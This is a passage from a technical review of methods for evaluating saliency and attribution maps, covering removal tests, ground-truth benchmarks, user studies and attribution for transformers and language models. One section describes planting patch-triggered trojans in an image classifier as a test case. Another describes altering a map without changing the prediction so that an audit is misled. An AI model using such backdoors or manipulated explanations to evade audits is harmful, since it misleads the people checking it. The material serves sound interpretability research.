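For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows what the correct relevance map looks like, so researchers test maps indirectly in three main ways. They remove the pixels that a map marks as relevant and record how the network's output changes, which assumes that the network's response to a damaged picture can show how it handled the intact one. They build a task or network in which they know the relevant region in advance, which assumes that the network uses that region. They also give maps to people and measure whether the people do a job better, which assumes that any benefit comes from the maps being accurate.

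### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores, deletion and insertion, that many later papers use. Deletion removes pixels from the picture, starting with the most relevant, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A smaller area under this curve is better. Insertion starts with an almost empty picture and adds the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred these scores to comparing maps with boxes drawn around objects, which penalises a map for correctly marking background that the classifier uses.

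Both curves depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. In the two-input network, with zero as the replacement value, removing x2 first takes the score from 5 to −1 and then to 0. Removing x1 first takes it from 5 to 4 and then to 0, so maps that rank x2 first do better on deletion. All eight maps in the earlier comparison rank x2 first, so they would get identical deletion and insertion scores, although their relevance for x1 ranges from −6.67 to 1.67.

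The scores also depend on what replaces a removed pixel. A classifier may mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas for a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the picture, so that the added pixels create fewer misleading edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

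*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that the deletion score favours sharp maps that pick out a few important regions, while the insertion score favours spread-out maps that also include secondary evidence. Computing the map on a finer grid improved the deletion score and using a coarser grid improved the insertion score, so a map's granularity affects how good it appears.

### Retraining after removal

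When pixels are greyed out, the score of a network trained on intact photographs may fall because the picture looks unfamiliar, not because evidence has been removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

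Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), builds this retraining into the test:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the most relevant 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower it is, the better the map.

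Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of pixels on every collection and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, and for the gradient and integrated gradients it was often worse than a single map. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring a single map without averaging brought it only slightly above random.

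These results are weaker evidence against the low-scoring methods than they seem, because ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the original. It measures how much information about the label remains in the picture, and the new network can use evidence that the original one ignored. In Janzing and colleagues' example, a model uses x1 and ignores its exact copy, x2. Removing x1 would not reduce a new model's accuracy, because that model could use x2. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features, and they remove several different fractions of the pixels partly to detect it.

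Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of why retraining is necessary shows the same shift. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and fitted a linear model. All 16 features shared a source of noise. When they removed the 12 features without signal first, the original model quickly lost its accuracy, while a retrained model stayed accurate until they began removing the informative features. The 12 features are suppressors, which a least-squares model generally needs to cancel the shared noise, so removing them does make the original model inaccurate. Hooker and colleagues instead take that result to be an error of the test without retraining.

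#### A preference for compact holes

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the result. They compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses the network. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle.

| Share of the picture removed | Accuracy after retraining, random pixels | Accuracy after retraining, random rectangle |
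|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle scores very well as an explanation under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues used scattered pixels as their random baseline, and they noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects. Part of these two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove.

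Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. In symbols,

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), X is the picture, A is the map, k is the processing, and Z stands for the network and the attribution method. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions.

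The inequality doesn't prove that the blurred maps are worse explanations. A noisy map can contain more information in this technical sense and still rank the pixels badly, and blurring may average out the noise. The random rectangle is clearer evidence because it contains no information about the network for blurring to bring out.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) independently found the same pattern when it ran ROAR on small photographs. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Deep SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did slightly better than the paper's proposed method, but smoothing that method's maps eliminated the difference.

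### How consistent the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated removal scores like psychological tests, which should give consistent results if they measure anything. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test pictures with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They scored each map by removing up to 100 pixels from the picture, without retraining the network.

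Small changes to the procedure changed which method did best. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best if they were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. Both removal orders should rank the methods the same way, since a good map should also identify the pixels that don't matter.

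Tomsett and colleagues traced part of this reversal to the filling. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give little relevance to large areas of one colour, and painting over such areas removes little information. Painting over the pixels along an edge doesn't remove the edge either, because it only changes the contrast. (A network retrained on such pictures could learn to read the painted outlines, which may help to explain why some maps did worse than random pixels on ROAR.)

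The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 if a score ranks the methods in the same order for every picture and about 0 if the order is random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was easy to predict. For a score that removes one pixel at a time and correlates the change with the pixel's relevance, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

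Averages over the whole test set were very stable, so these scores can still compare methods on a large collection under a fixed procedure, but they are a poor guide to which map to trust for one new picture. Some of the variation may reflect real differences, since different methods could be better for different pictures. Tomsett and colleagues used a single network, which they present as an illustration of what can go wrong.

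#### A case from breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the deletion procedure matters in a medical setting. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches, to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They then deleted patches by replacing them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, or by attention masking, which makes the network skip them. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

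| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps look hardly better than random, and HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradient) looks slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the black patches, far darker than anything in the scans, disrupted the network so much that the order of removal barely mattered.

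The ranking also depended on the choice of class. Some methods explain a particular class, while others only show where the network's attention went. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. This raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475 and moved it from joint first to last among the methods tested. The area for another method, GMAR, hardly changed.

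They also say that the size of the removed pieces, and whether one tracks the predicted or the true class, can affect a result, although they didn't vary either. Their statement that rankings depend strongly on the replacement needs some qualification, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two class-specific methods under all four replacements, and the differences between them were within the margins of error. The network also classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

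Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude that existing scores don't allow a fair comparison because each makes its own implicit assumptions. Binder and colleagues had already encountered this problem when guided backpropagation did well on covering tests but badly on randomization tests.

### Scenes with a known answer

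A test in which the correct region is already known doesn't need damaged pictures. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* describes such a test, the benchmark on which the z+ rule did so well. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface, along with 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex.

Arras and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the object the question asks about. If that object covers n pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the n most relevant pixels that lie on it. The table gives the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

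| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+ rule, with the rule for bounded pixels in the first layer) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

This order conflicts with the results of the other tests. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation do well here but were worse than random on ROAR. Grad-CAM comes last but passed the 2018 randomization test. Arras and colleagues consider their own test more trustworthy because the others alter the pictures or the network. One of them, Samek, had helped to develop LRP. The tests also measure different things. Sixt and Landgraf's replication showed that a method can find the right object without depending much on the upper layers.

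The scores are also higher than a user should expect, because Arras and colleagues tried several settings for each method, and ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one number, then reported the best result on the same questions. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as the baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower under the settings its developers recommend. A user without a known answer can't choose settings this way. All ten ways of merging the channels produce positive values, so the test doesn't check whether a map gets the sign of the evidence right.

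Arras and colleagues checked the assumption that the network relies on the object by looking at questions about colour, whose answers are visible only on the object. The scores were much the same. Still, a network may need information from other objects to identify "the tiny cyan sphere", so some relevance outside the sphere could be correct. Grad-CAM scored low partly because its maps are too coarse to fit a small object. Its mass accuracy rose to 0.29 for large objects.

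### Triggers planted in a network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted the answer in the network instead of the scene. They used trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone builds into a network, usually by tampering with its training data. They trained an ImageNet network further on pictures of which 1 in 3,000 had a small patch added and a false label. Afterwards, a smiley-face patch made the network classify 95.8% of the test pictures as "bullfrog", and a clownfish patch made it classify 93.3% as "albatross". Two other patches each worked on only one kind of object. A green star made the network classify 98% of wallets as orangutans, and a strawberry made it classify 92% of red wolves as geese.

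These success rates come from adding the patch and recording the output, so the patch almost certainly drives the decision, and a good map should mark it. Casper and colleagues used 16 attribution methods from a standard software library to compute maps for 100 patched pictures on two networks, then correlated each map with the true location of the patch.

Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. The gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two methods that replace features did modestly better on average. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the picture at a time and records the change in the score, consistently beat the edge detector. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with features that are very small or very large, or that work only in combination, so it may not do as well on other faults as it did on compact patches.

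The correlation is also a strict standard. If a network recognised the smiley by its eyes and mouth, a correct map would leave the rest of the patch blank and score lower, but it could still alert an engineer to the trigger. The experiment shows that most maps don't outline the patch well, but it doesn't measure how often a person looking at the maps would notice the trigger.

### Faults that nobody suspects

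In the trojan test, the researchers already had pictures containing the trigger. Casper and colleagues stress that this is unrealistically favorable to the maps, since a map can only show how a network treats features in the pictures its user has. Someone whose pictures contain no smiley faces can't use a map to discover that a smiley face makes the network classify a picture as a bullfrog.

Two studies led by Adebayo examine how much the usefulness of maps depends on what the user already knows. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested whether attribution methods could detect four kinds of fault: a shortcut in the training data, mislabelled training examples, randomized weights, and pictures unlike those the network was trained for. The methods could identify the shortcut. But for the unfamiliar pictures, some maps looked much like those of a network trained on that kind of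 picture, so a viewer would have had no warning.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that the earlier study assumed the tester knew about the shortcut in advance. Finding an unknown shortcut is harder, and the 2022 study shows that straightforward use of the same methods may fail at it. A user who suspects a tag in the corner can check whether the map highlights the corner, but a user with no suspicion sees relevance spread over many features and has to guess which of them is a problem. The watermark experiments also show that a conspicuous feature can be highlighted whether or not the network has learned a shortcut from it.

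Maps can sometimes help, despite the 2022 result. Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to discover an unsuspected shortcut in the horse photographs, though their procedure took far more work than looking at a few overlays.

### What people can do with a map

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared what people gain from maps with how well the maps score on standard metrics. They showed each participant maps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The analysis covers 166 people, recruited as graduates in information or communication technology. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures of one class with their maps, estimated the network's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six further pictures it would classify correctly.

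| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Participants with Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy best. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than those with LIME maps, but not significantly fewer than those with guided backpropagation maps. Yet guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores, including deletion. The three groups reported equal trust in the maps and satisfaction with them, so their opinions were no guide to which maps helped more.

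The groups differed by only two or three percentage points, and no group worked without maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the maps helped. Kares and colleagues also looked for links between the scores and people's performance. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. Each link is based on only 12 picture classes per method, so it may reflect which classes were easy to judge.

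Earlier experiments had found a similar gap. Kares and colleagues report that in a 2022 study by Colin and colleagues, scores for faithfulness to the model didn't predict how well people could anticipate a classifier's decisions. In the same 2022 study, Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for only one of three classifiers. A 2024 review found that explanations raised trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with no explanation or a random one. Higher trust would be a doubtful sign of success anyway, because a convincing but wrong map could also produce it.

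### Changing the map but not the prediction

Someone with an interest in the outcome can also tamper with a map. Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies in which imperceptible changes to a picture altered its saliency map. Such an attack can alter the map without changing the prediction, because a network's gradients can change abruptly where its output hardly changes.

The two-input network has such a place where h2 switches off. At (1, 2.99) the score is 7.97, and gradient times input gives the map (−1, 8.97). At (1, 3.01) the score is 8.02 and the map is (2, 6.02). The input and the score each change by less than 1%, but x1 changes from evidence against the output to evidence for it. A deep network has many such switching points, and an attacker can search across them for a nearby picture whose map suits the attacker.

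Both maps correctly describe the slopes at their own inputs, so the attack doesn't reveal a calculation error. It matters for audits because a reassuring map is weak evidence that a company's network ignores a forbidden feature if the company chose the pictures used to explain it.

### How practitioners check their maps

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how often researchers and practitioners run any of these tests. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 18% were about feature attribution, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. The language model's answers covered only what the papers claimed, and they matched the researchers' own answers in 88% of a sample of 25.

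Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was by far the most common approach; 70.6% of respondents used it, with 16 different techniques among them. People chose a method mostly because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

Of the 34 respondents, who could choose several answers, 44.1% said they had checked their explanations against expert knowledge, 38.2% had used sanity checks, 35.3% had used quantitative scores and 11.8% had run user studies. Another 23.5%, or eight people, hadn't tested faithfulness or had assumed it. These percentages are rough because the sample is small.

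The most common check is risky because even an untrained network can produce a map that looks sensible to an expert. In the same survey, 44.1% of respondents said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem in practice, yet 76.5% had found the explanations at least moderately helpful.

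## Remedies that change the method, the model or the claim

Among earlier remedies, PatternAttribution uses data to keep suppressors out of the relevance map, and contrastive LRP subtracts what the maps for different classes have in common. Most newer work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models, and much of it compares relevance with the effects of intervening inside the network.

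### Rules for attention

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens, uses softmax to turn one token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values:

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d), O = A·V

An attention layer computes queries, keys and values V from the tokens. It scores the queries against the keys, turns the scores into attention weights A, and outputs A·V. The usual LRP rules assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but in attention both A and V depend on the input, and each weight in A depends on all the scores for its query. CP-LRP, a method from 2022, avoids this difficulty by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all relevance through the values. Its maps therefore can't show why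 a layer gave one token more weight than another.

*AttnLRP* has a rule for each operation:

- In the product A·V, each term gets relevance in proportion to its size, and its two factors take half each. Shapley values with a zero baseline also divide a product equally.
- At the softmax, a score xᵢ with weight sᵢ gets Rᵢ = xᵢ·(R′ᵢ − sᵢ·Σⱼ R′ⱼ), where R′ is the relevance that has arrived at the weights.
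- Normalization layers, which divide a token's numbers by their typical size, pass relevance on unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant. A Taylor expansion at the actual input would leave almost all the relevance with a constant term, so *AttnLRP* expands around zero.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 3 and 1, the output is 2.64 + 0.12 = 2.76. Half of this, 1.38, goes to the values and the other half to the weights, split into 1.32 and 0.06. The softmax rule then gives the first score 2·(1.32 − 0.88·1.38) = 0.21 and the second score nothing. The remaining 1.17 is assigned to a constant term. *AttnLRP* justifies this loss by arguing that softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores.

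That is a fair argument, but the rule still compares each score with zero, which has no special meaning for a softmax. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged but changes the relevances from (0.21, 0) to (0.31, −0.10), so the constant-shift problem recurs inside the network.

The main test in *AttnLRP* removes the most relevant tokens or image patches first, then repeats the removal with the least relevant first, and measures the area between the two curves, with a larger area being better.

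| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the vision transformer, nearly all of the improvement over the original CP-LRP comes from the gamma rule in the ordinary layers, and the attention rules add only 0.13. The attention rules seem to matter more in language models. When Mixtral answered questions about a text, the most relevant token lay in the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5 the figures were 94% and 91%. *AttnLRP* attributes the larger gap on Mixtral to that model's additional nonlinear parts. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based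 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of LRP for transformers also lacked rules for the activation functions outside attention, so a comparison with one of them wouldn't isolate the effect of the attention rules.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* found the opposite ranking with a different test. It compared relevance with the effect of removing one token at a time from film reviews classified by BERT, and CP-LRP tracked these effects better than AttnLRP did. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers. The paper suggests that when several scores are large and similar, the local slopes of the softmax poorly predict the effect of removing a whole token.

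Another problem is that the rule for products gives relevances that depend on the order of multiplication. For 2·3·4 = 24, a network that multiplies the first two numbers first gets relevances of 6, 6 and 12, and one that multiplies the last two first gets 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24. AttnLRP ranks tokens clearly better than gradients do, but its relevances don't equal the effects of deleting those tokens.

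### Positions, and rules for any network

Attention alone doesn't account for the order of tokens, so transformers have to encode their positions. Some add a learned list of numbers for each position to the token's list. The LLaMA models instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed that LRP methods for transformers gave positions no relevance, and proposed treating each position as a further input. If a model adds positions to tokens, the epsilon rule divides relevance between the two. If it rotates queries and keys, half of the relevance at each query and key goes to the rotation.

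The paper tested its relevance maps by masking tokens in order of relevance and measuring the error in the model's output. On LLaMA 2-7B, the error score fell from 7.63 with AttnLRP to 6.52 with the new method, a gain of 14.5%. On LLaMA 3-8B, the gain was about 8% for multiple-choice questions and 3% for predicting the next word. The paper reports a 51% gain for the small Tiny-LLaMA, but its table shows that this figure is for a version using position relevance alone, and that the full method gained 39%. With vision transformers, the new maps were better at identifying unimportant patches, but in half of the comparisons they were slightly worse at identifying the most important ones.

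Position relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP on most of the text tests. This is weaker evidence for the importance of position than it seems, because the relevance assigned to the rotation comes from queries and keys that also depend on the tokens. The method's last step adds up only positive relevances, so the finished map can't show that a word counted against the prediction. It also doesn't sum to the score, even though Bakish and colleagues had criticised earlier methods for violating conservation.

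Each new architecture has also required new LRP code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) address this in *Always Keep Your Promises* by assigning rules to basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, instead of whole layers. Software for training networks records these operations to compute gradients, but it saves only the numbers that a gradient needs. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software discards a and b, but LRP needs them to divide c's relevance between them. Their program postpones this step, continues down the network until it can reconstruct the missing numbers, and then completes the postponed calculations.

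The program's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for images, text and sound. Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the maps on only four networks. The program and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a vision transformer, measured by the area between removal curves. On VGG-16, the program scored 1.77, against 1.69 for an existing LRP package.

Automatic coverage doesn't determine which rule is right. For addition, the researchers suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of a and b. Bach and colleagues had used this division as a counterexample because it gives positive relevance to a term that lowers the sum. For the vision transformer, the researchers also had to choose two gamma values and skip the softmax.

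*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes another one-pass method. It starts from the direction in the network's last layer that raises a given word's score and carries that direction backwards through the network. It uses AttnLRP's softmax expansion and gives up completeness for stability. On Llama-3.1-8B, it had the best combined score on three data sets in tests that remove or retain important tokens. On film reviews it scored 30.2, against 11.9 for the next best method. The comparison didn't include AttnLRP, so it doesn't show which of the two is better.

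All of these methods improve the backward pass. The evidence for them comes mostly from removal tests, which depend on how a network reacts to damaged inputs. The methods still give each token one number relative to a chosen reference, and they can't distinguish a token that carries information about the answer from one that cancels noise.

### Activation patching and its shortcuts

Activation patching tests a claim about an internal step directly. A researcher runs the network on an original input and on a second input that differs in one respect, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes:

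effect = L(original run with the component's activation replaced) − L(original run)

L is the output of interest, often a difference between two logits. Suppose the two-input network's original input is (1, 2) and the second is (0, 2). The hidden neuron h1 changes from 3 to 2, and h2 changes from 1 to 0. Replacing only h1 with its second value lowers the score from 5 to 3, while replacing only h2 raises it from 5 to 6.

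Each component requires a separate run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient at the original input. The estimate is exact for h1 and h2 because the output is linear in them. For the input x1, the gradient is −1 and the change is −1, so the estimate is +1, but the true effect is −1.

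*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as the true effects. Their quality can also differ sharply between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimates with true effects in two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero.

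*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. If a component has activation a and relevance R = a·ρ, its estimated effect is the change in a times ρ. In the two-input network, LRP-0 gives a ρ equal to the gradient, so the estimate for x1 stays at +1. The z+ rule gives a ρ of 1.67 and an estimate of −1.67, which has the right sign but is too large in magnitude.

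The main experiments used LRP-0 for the linear layers and no special rule for attention, so those parts match attribution patching. Unlike attribution patching, the method treats the divisor in normalization layers as a constant, and at each activation function it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. In models that multiply two signals together, it gives each signal half the relevance.

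The test of the method used sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The second input in each pair swapped the names. The table gives correlations with the true patching effects over 100 pairs of sentences. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the feed-forward blocks are the layers between the attention layers.

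| Model | Residual stream: gradient | RelP | Attention: gradient | RelP | Feed-forward: gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

This is the best evidence so far that LRP coefficients can predict interventions. RelP beat the gradient in every comparison except the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, where the gradient was already almost perfect. But the agreement was weakest in the largest model, where a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, so real patching is still needed to check the important components in a model of that size. Correlation also ignores scale, so it can be high even if every estimated effect is too large.

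Li and Subramani (2026) used RelP independently in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of five language models on six tasks. They compared it with a method that, like integrated gradients, averages gradients between the two inputs. The two methods' scores for the same components had a rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of components the two methods selected for the same task overlapped less (0.23, where 1 means identical sets) than the gradient method's own sets for two different tasks (0.56).

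The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong. Disabling the selected components generally harmed the model more than disabling random ones, but it harmed performance on other tasks nearly as much as on the intended one. The difference was 5.4 percentage points for RelP and 0.7 for the gradient method. A component can therefore be necessary for an answer even if identifying it explains little about how the model found that particular answer.

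Patching also needs a second input, which serves as a baseline. Swapping two names reveals the components that distinguish the names, but not those that detect that the sentence needs a name. RelP needs a second input too, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that it is hard to apply when the input has no natural counterpart.

### SHAP scores for sparse features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with one meaning each. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution to such features in GPT-2 Small, using a dictionary of 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer.

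Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's features to predict whether a film review is positive, and computed SHAP values for the probes' scores. The better probe was right 76% of the time. The researchers then strengthened each of 116 features in turn and measured how far the language model's own output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

SHAP weakly predicted the size of the shifts, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. It didn't predict their direction, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. Yet SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another fairly well on the neural network (0.42 to 0.80), so agreement among attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

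Part of this failure comes from the set-up. SHAP explained the probe, but the interventions acted on the language model, which may use the features differently. Steering also adds a fixed amount to a feature, so the right quantity to compare with its effect is a sensitivity. The linear probe's weights, which are its sensitivities, did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41. A linear SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so positive and negative values nearly cancel over many sentences. Averaging doesn't fully explain the failure, because the correlations for direction were still only 0.14 and 0.10 when Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP values for single sentences with the effects of switching features off.

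Another test used edits for which the changed features were known. When the edit added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attribution scores identified the changed features fairly well (an AUROC of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5). They did no better than guessing (0.52) when the edit deleted the only emotional word. A feature that the deletion turned off is probably close to its reference value and so gets little relevance, as the missing watermark did in the pictures of cats and dogs.

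These results show that using more meaningful units of explanation doesn't fix an attribution that is mismatched to the question. They don't contradict RelP, which explains the same output that the intervention changes.

### Models built to be decomposed

Another approach is to design a network whose output divides exactly. In a B-cos network, each neuron multiplies its weighted sum by a power of the cosine between its input and its weights:

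output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w·x), with w of length 1

The neuron responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. Because the network has no offsets, it equals one linear function for a given input, and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

An exact decomposition of this kind doesn't make the contributions equal to the effects of deletion. For example, a single neuron with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (1, 2) has a weighted sum of 2.2 and a cosine of 0.98, so the output is 2.16, of which x1 contributes 0.59 and x2 contributes 1.57. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output to 1.28, a fall of 0.88 rather than 0.59, because the cosine changes too. The two-input network also had an exact decomposition, (−1, 6), which didn't predict the effects of deletion either. Beyond exactness,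 the B-cos design adds the pressure on the weights to match the input.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that is designed to make its outputs explainable. The team included Adebayo, who led the 2018 randomization tests. Between the transformer and the layer that produces the logits, the model has a module that represents the text as a sum of concepts with human-readable names, plus a remainder that the named concepts don't cover. Each logit is linear in this sum, so it divides exactly into one contribution per concept and one from the remainder. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see what the model then writes.

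Steerling-8B's training also addresses the problem of damaged inputs. The model learned to fill in masked tokens, so a masked token is a normal input that means "no information here", unlike a grey patch given to an ordinary classifier.

For this design, the researchers extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. The concept module takes up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

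That comparison mixes the effect of making a model interpretable with the effect of using a different amount of computation. Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computation. The module caused a small loss that stayed constant with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. This is good evidence against the common assumption that a model must become much weaker to be explainable.

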